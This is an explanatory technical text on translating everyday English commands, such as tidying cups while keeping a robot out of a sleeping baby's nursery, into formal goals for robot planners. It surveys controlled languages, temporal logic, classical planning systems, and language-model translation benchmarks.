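Jeong and colleagues defend their measure with an experiment in which models translated English into a constructed language and back. The chrF++ scores of the resulting English correlated strongly (about 0.82) with a measure designed to compare meanings. This supports using chrF++ to compare models over many sentences, but it doesn't show whether the one sentence a parent has to trust is right. A parser would not catch the missing `na` ("not") either, because the order to enter the nursery is grammatical.

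### Attempto and the case for restricted English

During the OpenCog discussion, Russell Wallace asked Goertzel whether users could just use an easy subset of English. Text adventure games had accepted fairly complex commands on home computers in the 1980s, and a newer system, Inform 7, let authors write whole games in restricted English.

Goertzel replied that this worked in a narrow domain but became difficult outside it. Without complicated conjunctions, comparisons and quantifiers, users would write many short sentences linked by words such as "it", and the program would have to work out what each one referred to. In 2004 his team had built a system for a government customer that asked users to confirm interpretations, but the domain was too broad for it to work smoothly.

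A controlled language deals with this problem by giving every permitted sentence one defined meaning, including its pronouns. Researchers at the University of Zurich began developing Attempto Controlled English in 1995. Its sentences look like ordinary English, and a parser translates them into a form of first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there is". Where English allows several readings, a fixed rule selects one:

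| Sentence | Attempto's interpretation | How to say the other thing |
|---|---|---|
| A robot lifts a cup with a handle. | The robot uses a handle to do the lifting | A robot lifts a cup that has a handle. |
| A robot puts a cup on a shelf. It is clean. | The shelf is clean | A robot puts a cup on a shelf. The cup is clean. |
| Every cup is on a shelf. | The cups may be on different shelves | There is a shelf that every cup is on. |

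In the first sentence, the "with" phrase modifies the verb. In the second, "it" refers to the most recent suitable noun. In the third, the formula keeps the order of the words, so "every" comes before "there is".

A program can easily apply these rules, but the resulting interpretation isn't always the one a person would choose. Most people would expect the cup to have the handle. The writer therefore has to learn the rules or check the paraphrase that the Attempto parser can produce, which shows how it interpreted the sentence.

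Attempto is less suitable for the nursery rule, because its verbs are in the present tense and its logic doesn't represent the order of events. A writer can say "If a baby sleeps then a robot does not enter a nursery", but somebody still has to specify that the prohibition applies throughout every nap.

### The nursery rule in FRET

Engineers who write requirements for aircraft and spacecraft often need such conditions on time. NASA's Ames Research Center developed FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, for this purpose. The user writes each requirement in a restricted English with six fields, and FRET translates it into temporal logic, the family that includes LTL. The nursery rule fills five of them:

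| Field | What it specifies | Nursery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The periods in which the requirement applies | in asleep mode |
| Condition | The event that triggers it | (none) |
| Component | The part of the system that must meet it | the robot |
| Shall | That this is a requirement | shall |
| Timing | When the response must hold | always |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy !in_nursery |

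The exclamation mark means "not", so the complete sentence is:

`in asleep mode the robot shall always satisfy !in_nursery`

The FRET sentence means the same as the LTL formula `G(asleep → ¬nursery)`. A parent could read the sentence without knowing any logic, but writing it takes some care. If the user leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually". The phrase "when asleep" is a condition that takes effect at the moment the baby falls asleep, or at the start if the baby is already sleeping.

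The two traces from the temporal logic examples show these differences. The robot enters the nursery at the end of the nap in the early trace and just after the nap in the late one. The parent wants a rule that only the early trace breaks.

| FRET sentence | Meaning | Early trace | Late trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| in asleep mode the robot shall always satisfy !in_nursery | Stay out for the whole of every nap | breaks it | obeys it |
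| in asleep mode the robot shall satisfy !in_nursery | Be out at some point in every nap | obeys it | obeys it |
| when asleep the robot shall always satisfy !in_nursery | Once a nap has begun, never be in the nursery again | breaks it | breaks it |
| when asleep the robot shall immediately satisfy !in_nursery | Be out at the moment a nap begins | obeys it | obeys it |

FRET accepts all four sentences, and a hurried reader could think any of them states the nursery rule. The second would let the robot spend most of the nap beside the cot.

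FRET's variables are also simpler than Lojban's or Attempto's predicates. The template can't express "every cup", so an engineer has to define a variable such as `tidy` elsewhere and connect it to the robot's data. The requirement `the robot shall eventually satisfy tidy` then covers the other half of the parent's command, if the definition of `tidy` includes all the right cups.

### What each choice costs

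The effort of making a goal precise falls on different people depending on the language:

| Language | Cost to the writer | Cost to the reader | Cost to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lojban | Months of study | The same study, or trust in a translator | Parsing is easy, but the translation into logic is incomplete |
| Loglish | Lojban's grammar, and a choice of sense for ambiguous words | Familiar words in an unfamiliar order | It needs databases of word senses and roles, and may choose wrongly |
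| Attempto | Learning the fixed rules and rewording sentences | Little effort, but a risk of reading it as ordinary English | Translation into logic is automatic, but timing needs separate treatment |
| FRET | Choosing the right scope, condition and timing | Little effort, with the same risk | Translation into temporal logic is automatic, but each variable needs a definition |

Lojban is unsuitable for most households because readers would have to learn it. The other parent or a babysitter may need to know what the robot has been told, and either could read the FRET sentence. One advantage of Lojban is that people who haven't studied it know they can't read it, whereas someone who reads the FRET sentence "when asleep the robot shall always satisfy !in_nursery" may feel sure of its meaning and be surprised when the robot refuses to fetch a cup from the nursery after the baby has woken.

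## Turning an English command into a plan

A parent who doesn't want to learn Lojban or FRET can type ordinary English and let software make it precise. The software has to find the phrases that refer to things, link them to things the robot knows about, build a formula and pass it to a planner. The robot then carries out the plan, checking as it goes that the world still matches the plan.

### The command, step by step

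Suppose it is nap time. The robot is in the kitchen, cups 1 and 2 are on the table, and cup 3 is in the nursery. The program interprets "the cups" as every cup in the house, and it applies "while the baby sleeps" only to the duty to keep out of the nursery.

| Step | What the program stores afterwards |
|---|---|
| Find the referring phrases | "the cups", "the cupboard", "the nursery", "the baby" |
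| Ground them | cup1, cup2 and cup3; cupboard; nursery; the baby monitor's signal, `asleep` |
| Build the formula | `F tidy ∧ G(asleep → ¬nursery)`, with `tidy` defined as "cup1, cup2 and cup3 are in the cupboard" |
| Plan | A list of eleven actions |
| Act and monitor | The present state, the next action, and whether the robot has broken the nursery rule |

Grounding means linking a word or predicate to the thing it stands for. In this step, the program determines which cups "the cups" refers to. A mistake is hard to find later because the formula no longer contains that phrase. If the program links it only to cups 1 and 2, the planner returns a correct four-action plan for those two, and checking the plan against the formula doesn't reveal the mistake.

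For all three cups, the plan is:

1. Load cup 1.
2. Load cup 2.
3. Put cup 1 away.
4. Put cup 2 away.
5. Drive to the hall.
6. Wait until the baby wakes.
7. Drive to the nursery.
8. Load cup 3.
9. Drive to the hall.
10. Drive to the kitchen.
11. Put cup 3 away.

An engineer has to add the waiting action to the domain model, with "the baby is awake" as its effect, or the planner will find no plan. The planner then treats the baby's waking as certain, so the robot has to check that the baby is awake.

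Shakey, the robot for which Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS, had a program for such checks called PLANEX. For each point in a plan, PLANEX had a list of the facts on which the remaining actions depended. Before each action, it checked these lists backwards from the end of the plan and resumed at the latest point for which all the listed facts were true.

Suppose the baby wakes and falls asleep again while the robot is still in the hall. If "the baby is awake" is a precondition of driving to the nursery, the list for action 7 is now false. The list for action 6 is true, so the robot waits again. If someone else has already put cup 3 in the cupboard, the list for the end of the plan, which is the goal itself, is true, and the robot stops. If no list is true, perhaps because cup 3 has disappeared, the robot needs a new plan.

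### Shakey's English interface

Researchers were already building programs that went from English to action in the 1960s. Coles, in *Talking with a Robot in English*, describes ENGROB, the program that let people type statements, questions and commands to Shakey. It had six components:

- a syntax analyser, which worked out the structure of the sentence;
- a semantic interpreter, which turned that structure into a formula of predicate calculus, another name for first-order logic;
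- a model of the robot's surroundings;
- a theorem prover, which drew conclusions from the model;
- a generator of English replies;
- a set of basic abilities for sensing and moving things.

For "Bring a box to room R1", a suitable goal is the one that STRIPS later worked on:

`(∃x)[BOX(x) ∧ INROOM(x,R1)]`

The formula replaces the word "a" with "there is" and the verb "bring" with its result. The same formula can represent the question "Is there a box in room R1?", which the theorem prover answers from the model without moving the robot.

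In 1969 the researchers told Shakey to push a box off a platform. Shakey had no arm and couldn't reach the box from the floor. It found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up and pushed the box off. The command didn't mention the ramp or the climb, and a person listing the steps would have had to think of both.

### SHRDLU and its subgoals

Terry Winograd built SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a little later. *SHRDLU the Robot* describes how the program controlled a simulated arm above a simulated table of coloured toy blocks. The user typed commands and read the replies on a screen. According to *WINOGRAD'S SHRDLU*, Winograd believed that syntax, meaning and inference had to be studied together, and he chose a small domain so that one program could handle all three.

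SHRDLU turned sentences into procedures. The phrase "the red block" became a search through the model for an object that was a block and was red. "Pick up" became a procedure with requirements of its own. Suppose the hand is holding a blue block and a green pyramid stands on the red block. "Pick up the red block" then leads to these steps:

1. Search for the red block. If there are several and the conversation doesn't settle which one the user means, ask.
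2. The hand must be empty, so make that a subgoal. Find a free space and put the blue block there.
3. The top of the red block must be clear, so make that a subgoal too. Move the pyramid to another free space.
4. Grasp the red block and lift it.

SHRDLU recorded which subgoal served which goal. When asked why it had moved the pyramid, it could answer that it did so to clear the red block.

STRIPS would find the same subgoals by searching through general descriptions of actions. For SHRDLU, Winograd wrote procedures for achieving each kind of result, including how to handle obstacles. This saved a lot of searching but limited the program to methods he had foreseen.

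### Why both stayed in small worlds

*Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) says the robot had a limited ability to perceive and model its environment. Shakey's tasks were finding routes and rearranging simple objects. SHRDLU did not need perception, because the simulation supplied a complete and correct list of the blocks.

Vocabulary was the other obstacle. A programmer had to define every new word in terms of predicates, and a new predicate could affect many existing actions, so the work grew faster than the vocabulary. Blocks need only a few predicates, for position, shape, size and colour. A cup can also be full, hot, dirty or broken, and each of these properties changes what may happen when the robot lifts, tips or stacks it.

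Language models have removed much of the work on vocabulary, because they can interpret words that nobody entered by hand. But for a planner to find a plan, somebody still has to specify what each action requires and what it changes.

### A language model that only translates

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, use the language model only to translate between English and PDDL. An expert writes the domain file once, which describes the robot's actions. For each task, the user describes the situation and the goal in English, and GPT-4 turns this description into the problem file. A classical planner then finds the plan, and GPT-4 translates it back into English.

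The prompt also contains one worked example, a description of a simpler task with its problem file. Without this example, GPT-4 invented a predicate, `empty`, in its file for a five-block task and omitted the fact that one block was on the table. With the example, it wrote a file the planner could solve.

The researchers tested the method on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. They also asked GPT-4 to write the plans itself, again with an example. The table counts the tasks for which each method found a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest:

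| Domain | Task | GPT-4 alone, out of 20 | LLM+P, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | Mix cocktails | 0 | 20 |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 6 | 18 |
| Floortile | Paint patterns on tiles | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers | Move objects between rooms | 10 | 20 |
| Storage | Move crates with hoists | 5 | 17 |
| Termes | Build towers and climb them | 0 | 4 |
| Tyreworld | Replace flat tyres | 3 | 18 |

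In total, GPT-4 alone solved 24 of 140 tasks and LLM+P solved 97. GPT-4's own plans mostly failed because they ignored preconditions. In Barman, for instance, they reused shot glasses without cleaning them. Most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, some files left out connections between tiles, so the planner couldn't move the robots across the floor.

The researchers also tried LLM+P on a real robot with one gripper. The user asked it to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away a soup can from the side table. GPT-4 wrote this goal:

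`(and (at mustard-bottle pantry) (at soup-can recycle-bin))`

It also wrote an instruction to minimise the total cost, which depended on the distances. The side table and the recycling bin were on the way to the pantry. After comparing the alternatives, the planner had the robot carry the bottle that far, put it down, throw away the can, then pick up the bottle and continue to the pantry, at a cost of 22. GPT-4's own plan, made without that comparison, also reached the goal, but it delivered the bottle first and came back for the can, at a cost of 31.

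### Separating the names from the sentence

The goals in LLM+P describe final states, so they can't express the nursery rule. For commands about order and avoidance, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, built Lang2LTL, which translates English into temporal logic. Its main idea is to deal with the names in a command separately from its structure. Take "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank":

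1. GPT-4 picks out the referring phrases, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. A second component looks up each phrase in a map database and finds the landmarks `walmart` and `chase`.
3. The program replaces the phrases with letters: "Go to A, but only after visiting B."
4. A smaller language model, trained for this job, translates the sentence as `F A ∧ (¬A U B)`.
5. The program puts the landmarks back: `F walmart ∧ (¬walmart U chase)`.

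The lookup in step 2 uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If g(r) is the embedding of the phrase and g(z) that of a landmark's description, the program chooses the landmark with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(r, z) = g(r) · g(z) / (‖g(r)‖ ‖g(z)‖)

The measure is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a phrase can match a landmark without containing its name, as "the bank" does here.

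This separation helps in new places because the translator's input contains no place names. Its output uses at most ten operators and five letters, however many landmarks the city has. Commands from any city or building can serve as training data, because they look alike once letters replace the names. Using Lang2LTL in another house requires a map of that house but no change to the translator.

Liu, Yang and colleagues distinguish five ways in which a new command can differ from the training data. Applied to the house, they are:

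| Difference | Training data | New command |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Go to the kitchen" | "Visit the kitchen" |
| Combination | Go to the kitchen; avoid the nursery | Go to the nursery |
| Vocabulary | Commands about the kitchen | A command about the pantry, which the training data never mention |
| Size of a known pattern | Visit two rooms | Visit three rooms |
| Pattern | Visits only | Wait in the hall until something happens |

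For training and testing, the researchers collected 1,156 commands covering 47 formula structures, based on 15 of the robot mission patterns that Menghi and his co-authors had catalogued. They swapped the letters around to produce 49,655 commands, then made a test set for 21 cities by inserting local landmarks into 100 commands per city.

Lang2LTL recognised the referring phrases with 98.0 per cent accuracy and matched them to landmarks with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It translated 81.8 per cent of the commands completely correctly. If the first two accuracies apply to whole commands and the errors are independent, both steps succeed about 96 per cent of the time, so most of the failures come from translating the structure. Accuracy also fell when the formula was a larger or smaller version of a known pattern, and it fell furthest when the pattern was new. Separating the landmarks from the structure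 therefore handles new places much better than new kinds of request.

Lang2LTL has two other limits that matter for the cups. It doesn't handle pronouns, and it links each phrase to only one landmark, choosing at random if a map contains two equally good matches. "The cups" refers to several objects, so the parent would have to name each cup or the designers would have to add support for sets of objects.

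A newer system, Rabiei, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *LTLCodeGen*, addresses a different weakness, which is that language models sometimes write formulas with a missing bracket or operand. Their system replaces object names with numbered identifiers and then asks the model for a short Python program. The program calls functions such as `ltl_always` and `ltl_not`, and running it prints the formula. For the nursery rule, the main line could be:

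`ltl_always(ltl_imply(asleep, ltl_not(nursery)))`

Language models have seen far more Python than temporal logic, so they make fewer syntax mistakes in Python. The functions put the brackets in the right places, but they can't check whether the model should have written `ltl_always` or `ltl_eventually`. In LTLCodeGen, every atom means that the robot is close to some kind of object, so an engineer would also have to add `asleep` as a new kind of atom.

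### A model that proposes and a component that judges

A language model can suggest sensible steps that a particular robot can't carry out. If a user asks for help with a spilled drink, the model may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot with a fixed list of skills such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table".

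SayCan gives each skill two scores. The language model estimates how likely the skill's description is as the next step for the instruction. A second component, trained on the robot's successes and failures, estimates from the camera image how likely the skill is to succeed now. With i for the instruction, s for the present state and ℓ for the skill's description, the combined score is:

p(success | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

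The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest. Suppose the robot is in the hall with no cup in sight. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Useful | Feasible | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a cup | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the nursery | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

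The language model prefers picking up a cup, but the robot looks for one first.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 per cent of them and carried out 74 per cent successfully. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. Without the feasibility score, the share of correct sequences in the mock kitchen fell to 67 per cent.

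SayCan has no goal formula. "Done" is one of the options on the list, so the language model's estimate determines when the robot stops. On the longest tasks, most failures came from stopping too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. A formula with an atom for each object would have shown that the second was still missing.

The nursery rule would cause more trouble. The feasibility score estimates whether the robot can drive to the nursery, which is no harder when a baby is asleep there. Only the language model's score could keep the robot out, and SayCan struggled with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Asking the model to write an explanation before scoring the skills helped. A follow-up system, Inner Monologue, told the model whether each skill had worked, which SayCan did not do.

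Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, use written rules to decide which actions a robot may take. An engineer lists the preconditions and effects of each action in PDDL. The language model writes a PDDL goal, and a planner solves as much of the task as it can. For the rest, the language model proposes steps, and the program blocks any step whose preconditions don't hold. For example, if the engineer makes "the baby is awake" a precondition of entering the nursery, the robot can't enter while the baby is asleep, however the command is worded.

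This system completed 99 per cent of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. On a real four-legged robot, it completed all ten test tasks, compared with 50 per cent for a language model alone and 30 per cent for a symbolic planner alone. Ten tasks are too few to show that the system is reliable, but the comparison is informative because the language model received the same prompt with and without the rules. The planner alone probably struggled with vague requests. In a related simulation, the researchers asked an agent with no "cook" action for a cooked egg, and it had to work out that it could use the stove.

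### A model that plans for itself

In the design that is simplest to set up, the language model writes a plan in words or code and the agent carries it out, with no separate planner or judge. In Code as Policies, for example, the model writes a Python program that calls the robot's functions. Liu, Yang and colleagues compared it with Lang2LTL on a four-legged robot in two indoor spaces. Lang2LTL handled 52 commands correctly, including 12 impossible ones, which its planner rejected before starting. Code as Policies produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the 52 and didn't detect the impossible ones. However, Code as Policies handled unusual wording better, and Lang2LTL failed on some combinations of patterns outside its training data.

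Better prompting can also improve a model's own plans. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) report in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* that their method, AoT+, beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks without outside tools. GPT-4's poor results in the LLM+P experiment therefore don't show what a language model can do with a different prompt.

A benchmark score may still not show how an agent reached the goal. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) therefore checked every action. They wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, ten of them unsolvable, but gave the agents only English descriptions. A validator used the hidden PDDL files to check whether each action was possible and whether the final state satisfied the goal.

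The researchers tested four models in two settings. Offline, the model wrote a complete plan or declared the task unsolvable. Online, it acted one step at a time and could query the current state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the attempt. They used six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online, for 1,800 attempts in all.

| Result | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
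| Best score on the 40 solvable tasks | 31 | 16 |
| Attempts at solvable tasks with an impossible action | 46–64%, depending on the prompt | 66–68%, depending on the agent design |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 22 of 240 attempts | 10 of 120 attempts |

The online agents should have done at least as well, because an agent can write the whole plan before carrying it out, and the step limit was high enough for every successful offline plan. But they checked the state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, barely changed the share of impossible actions. The critic saw the same history as the agent and couldn't check the state itself.

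The low score on unsolvable tasks matters because the parent's command is itself unsolvable if "while the baby sleeps" limits both duties. The agents in this test would usually have tried to carry it out anyway. When a task was unsolvable, they said so in fewer than one attempt in ten. They wrongly declared a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts.

The four models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They were old by October 2026, so these figures do not describe the agents people were using then. The researchers chose models without training in long reasoning because the prompting methods dated from before such training. Average offline success varied more between models (17 to 61 per cent) than between prompts (28 to 48 per cent), so a newer model could change the results considerably. The testing method will remain useful after the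 scores are out of date, because the same hidden files can check any agent.

### What speaks for each design

| Design | Main advantage | What somebody has to supply | What enforces the nursery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model translates and a planner plans | The plan is certain to satisfy the formula, if the domain model is right | A domain model or map, and a planner that accepts the formula | The formula, throughout the plan |
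| The model proposes and another component judges | The agent can attempt tasks that nobody has fully modelled, with fewer impossible steps | A list of skills, with success estimates or preconditions | The judge, if its rules mention the baby |
| The model plans for itself | It needs no domain model and copes with unusual wording | A description of the tools | The model's own reading of the command |

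The designs also differ when no plan exists. A planner that searches every possibility can prove that there is none, though in a large domain it may run out of time first. SayCan always has a highest-scoring skill, so it continues until "done" scores highest. A model that plans for itself has to detect that the goal can't be reached.

The two halves of the parent's command can use different designs. Tidying is open-ended, and a language model can deal with objects that aren't on any map, such as a cup behind the sofa. The nursery rule is short, rarely changes and refers to one room and one signal, so an engineer can write it as a precondition that blocks the door whatever plan the model proposes.

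## How often language models translate goals correctly

A planner works on whatever formula it receives, so an English interface depends on accurate translation. Published rates of correct translation on one benchmark include 25 per cent and 100 per cent. Much of the difference is due to newer models, but researchers also disagree about what counts as a correct translation.

### Four standards

Researchers score a translation by one or more of these standards:

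- It parses: a program can read it as correctly written PDDL or LTL.
- A planner can solve it: some plan leads from the file's starting state to its goal.
- It matches a reference: it contains the same statements as a translation that the researchers already have for that text.
- It means the same as the reference: the two describe the same task, even if they look different. Researchers call this semantic equivalence.

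Suppose a parent asks for all three cups to go in the cupboard, and the reference goal is `(and (in cup1 cupboard) (in cup2 cupboard) (in cup3 cupboard))`. A language model could produce any of these:

| Translation | Parses | Solvable | Matches | Means the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(and (in cup1 cupboard) (in cup2 cupboard)` | no | no | no | no |
| `(and (in cup1 cupboard) (in cup1 tray))` | yes | no | no | no |
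| `(exists (?c - cup) (in ?c cupboard))` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `(forall (?c - cup) (in ?c cupboard))` | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The reference with its atoms in another order | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first line lacks a closing bracket, and the second requires a cup to be in two places at once. The line with `exists` is more dangerous. It means only that some cup is in the cupboard, so a planner would have the robot load cup 1, put it away and stop. A plan validator would confirm that both actions are possible and that the goal is true at the end, because neither program receives the parent's sentence.

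A mistake in the starting state can pass the same checks. If the translation wrongly places cup 3 on the kitchen table, the planner finds a plan that doesn't take the robot near the nursery, and the mistake shows up only when the robot reaches for the cup.

### How Planetarium tests for equivalence

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Velez and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) measures how many solvable translations are wrong. Its benchmark contains 145,918 English descriptions, each with a reference problem file. The problems come from three domains: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and a simplified Floor Tile (robots paint tiles).

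Two problems in the same domain are equivalent if a one-to-one pairing f of their atoms turns one problem into the other. With I for the starting state and S_g for the set of goal-states, the main conditions are:

I₂ = {f(p) | p ∈ I₁}

S_g2 = {{f(p) | p ∈ s} | s ∈ S_g1}

Replacing each atom p of the first problem with its partner f(p) must give the second problem's starting state and exactly its goal-states. Listing every state would take too long, so Zuo and colleagues compare graphs instead:

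1. For each problem, the program draws one graph of the starting state and one of the goal. Each object and each atom is a node, and lines connect an atom to its objects. Labels on the lines record the predicate and the position of each object, so `on(A,B)` and `on(B,A)` give different graphs.
2. It adds to the goal graph every atom that must be true in all the goal-states the agent can reach.
3. It joins the two graphs of each problem and looks for a way to pair the nodes of one problem with those of the other so that all the lines and labels agree.

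The second step is needed because people leave out facts that follow from the ones they state. With three blocks, "A is on B and B is on C" describes a single tower, so C must be on the table, nothing can be on A and the robot's hand must be empty. A goal that states only the first two facts therefore means the same as one that states all five, and the program adds the missing three before comparing them. If the goal is only "A is on B", block C could be in several places, so the program adds nothing about it.

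Some descriptions don't specify which objects to use. If the goal is a tower of three blocks, any choice of blocks should count as correct. For these problems, the program compares the starting states and the goals separately, so it can match an object to one object in the starting state and a different one in the goal.

The rules for filling in missing facts depend on the domain, and Zuo and colleagues wrote them by hand. As a result, the benchmark is limited to three domains, and later studies often have to use a cruder comparison.

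GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote files that could be parsed in 96.1 per cent of cases and solved in 94.4 per cent, but only 24.8 per cent were correct. Nearly three quarters of its solvable files therefore described the wrong problem. The best model in the study, a version of Gemma 2 27B trained on the task, wrote correct files in 34.2 per cent of cases.

Some of these errors had little to do with understanding English. The Blocksworld and Gripper files in the benchmark don't give objects types, but the models often added them, probably because they had seen many typed versions of these domains in training. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored types. The models also had more trouble with descriptions that summarise a state, such as "gather all balls into one room", than with descriptions that list every atom.

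The references can be at fault too. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found two defects in the Floor Tile texts that make 3,086 of the 6,172 contradict their references. In their sample of 300 problems from all three domains, 58 had this fault, so no model could be expected to score above 80.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.7 per cent, failing only 3 of the 242 problems without the fault. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 58.0 per cent, or about 72 per cent of those 242. Nearly all the wrong files in this test ran without an error message.

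### Newer models on the same benchmark

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compares the checks that a working system could make with checks against a reference. ("NL" stands for natural language.) The system accepts a file if it parses, fits the domain file, has a solution that a validator confirms, and agrees with the English according to a language model acting as a critic. The translator gets up to three attempts. The researchers consult the reference only afterwards.

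The table gives the final results on about 60 problems from Planetarium. A "structural match" means the objects, starting facts, goal facts and any quantity to minimise or maximise are the same as in the reference, apart from object names.

| Model | Worked example in the prompt | Accepted | Equivalent | Structural match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | no | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | yes | 58% | 42% | 42% |
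| GPT-5.5 | no | 100% | 93% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 98% | 98% | 91% |
| Opus 4.7 | no | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Opus 4.7 | yes | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Accepted files are now more likely to be correct, but some still describe the wrong problem. The system accepted all 59 files that GPT-5.5 completed without an example, and four of them described the wrong problem. Opus 4.7 matched the meaning of every reference, so the sample probably included few of the faulty Floor Tile texts.

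A translation can differ from the reference in structure and still be correct, as the last column shows. Without an example, Opus 4.7 wrote 60 files with the right meaning, but 14 of them didn't match the reference in structure. The structural comparison allows for different names. If the reference has block a on block b and the translation has y on z, it pairs y with a and z with b, then checks whether everything else agrees. But it doesn't add facts that follow from the stated ones, so it would treat the two-atom and five-atom descriptions of the tower as different goals.

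### Goals with times and numbers

Many domains allow only the structural comparison. Rosa and colleagues also used 60 problems in PDDL 2.1, a version of the language that can express durations and quantities such as fuel. The problems involve crates, delivery drivers and planetary rovers, and in each one the planner must minimise or maximise something. Nobody has written an equivalence test for these domains.

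| Model | Accepted, without and with an example | Structural match, without and with an example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50%, 73% | 0%, 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98%, 97% | 7%, 13% |
| Opus 4.7 | 93%, 100% | 25%, 22% |

For the two stronger models, the system accepted 93 to 100 per cent of the files, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched the reference. The true share of correct translations could be almost anywhere between these figures. Some mismatches are probably harmless differences in how the files describe the objects or the starting state, while others are mistakes.

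In one clear mistake, GPT-4.1-mini translated only part of an English goal. The goal was for a rover to deliver a soil sample and "minimize the recharge counter", but the file contained the delivery and no instruction to minimise anything. The planner could still find a plan, and the critic accepted the file.

To find out how far they could trust the critic, Rosa and colleagues read 24 of the GPT-4.1-mini files themselves:

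| Critic's decision | Faithful to the English | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic agreed with the human judgment in 13 cases, and coin tosses would have agreed in about 12. In one wrong rejection, it claimed that a crate can't be "clear" while standing on another crate. In that domain, "clear" means only that nothing is on top of the crate. The sample is small, and the researchers did not repeat the test with GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, which may be better critics.

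### Translating into temporal logic

For LTL, researchers don't need a separate equivalence test for each domain. Two formulas mean the same if they are true of exactly the same traces, and software can check this for any pair. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, used this standard to score Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra:

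| Instructions | Number | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot visits places, moves objects and takes photos | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Deeply nested conditions on five colours | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands for a rover in a mine | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% |

These models are among the most recent tested on translation, yet they mistranslated about a quarter of the nested conditions. The researchers ran each model only once.

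The sentences about colours come from data in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* by Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), who tested other models. They found that success fell as the formula grew larger and its operators became more deeply nested. The length of the English sentence predicted success less consistently. A short command such as "whenever the baby is asleep, stay in the hall until the doorbell rings" can therefore be harder to translate than a long list of rooms to visit.

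Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, also found that a requirement's apparent difficulty was a poor guide to whether models would translate it correctly. All their models succeeded on one requirement that the researchers had rated hard, but they often reversed the "if … then" in another. For the nursery rule, this mistake would turn `G(asleep → ¬nursery)` into `G(¬nursery → asleep)`. The second formula means that the baby is asleep whenever the robot is out of the nursery. A robot that obeyed it would have to be in the nursery whenever the baby was awake, and could stay there during the nap.

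Such a formula parses and some traces satisfy it, so simple checks don't catch the mistake. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7 per cent of a specialised translator's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8 per cent were equivalent to the reference. On the same test, GPT-4o reached 14.7 per cent even with five examples in its prompt. The texts differ from those used by Schön and colleagues, so newer models may not explain the whole difference in scores.

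### Goals written by game testers

Most benchmarks assume that a correct translation exists. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) also tested whether models recognise when none exists. They collected 90 goals from staff at their company, half of which could not be written as goals for a planner. The goals covered four games and four standard planning domains, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain files.

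Each model received the domain file, a list of objects and one goal. It had to write the goal in PDDL or explain in two or three sentences why this was impossible. An earlier version of the prompt did not give reasons why a goal might be inexpressible, and the models often wrote formulas for inexpressible goals.

The researchers published their results in September 2026 but used models from around the middle of 2025. The numbers of correct answers below follow from the percentages they give, which range from 92 to 96:

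| Model | Correct, out of 90 | Wrote a formula for an inexpressible goal, out of 45 | Refused an expressible goal, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 4 | 2 |
| o3 | 84 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 3 | 0 |
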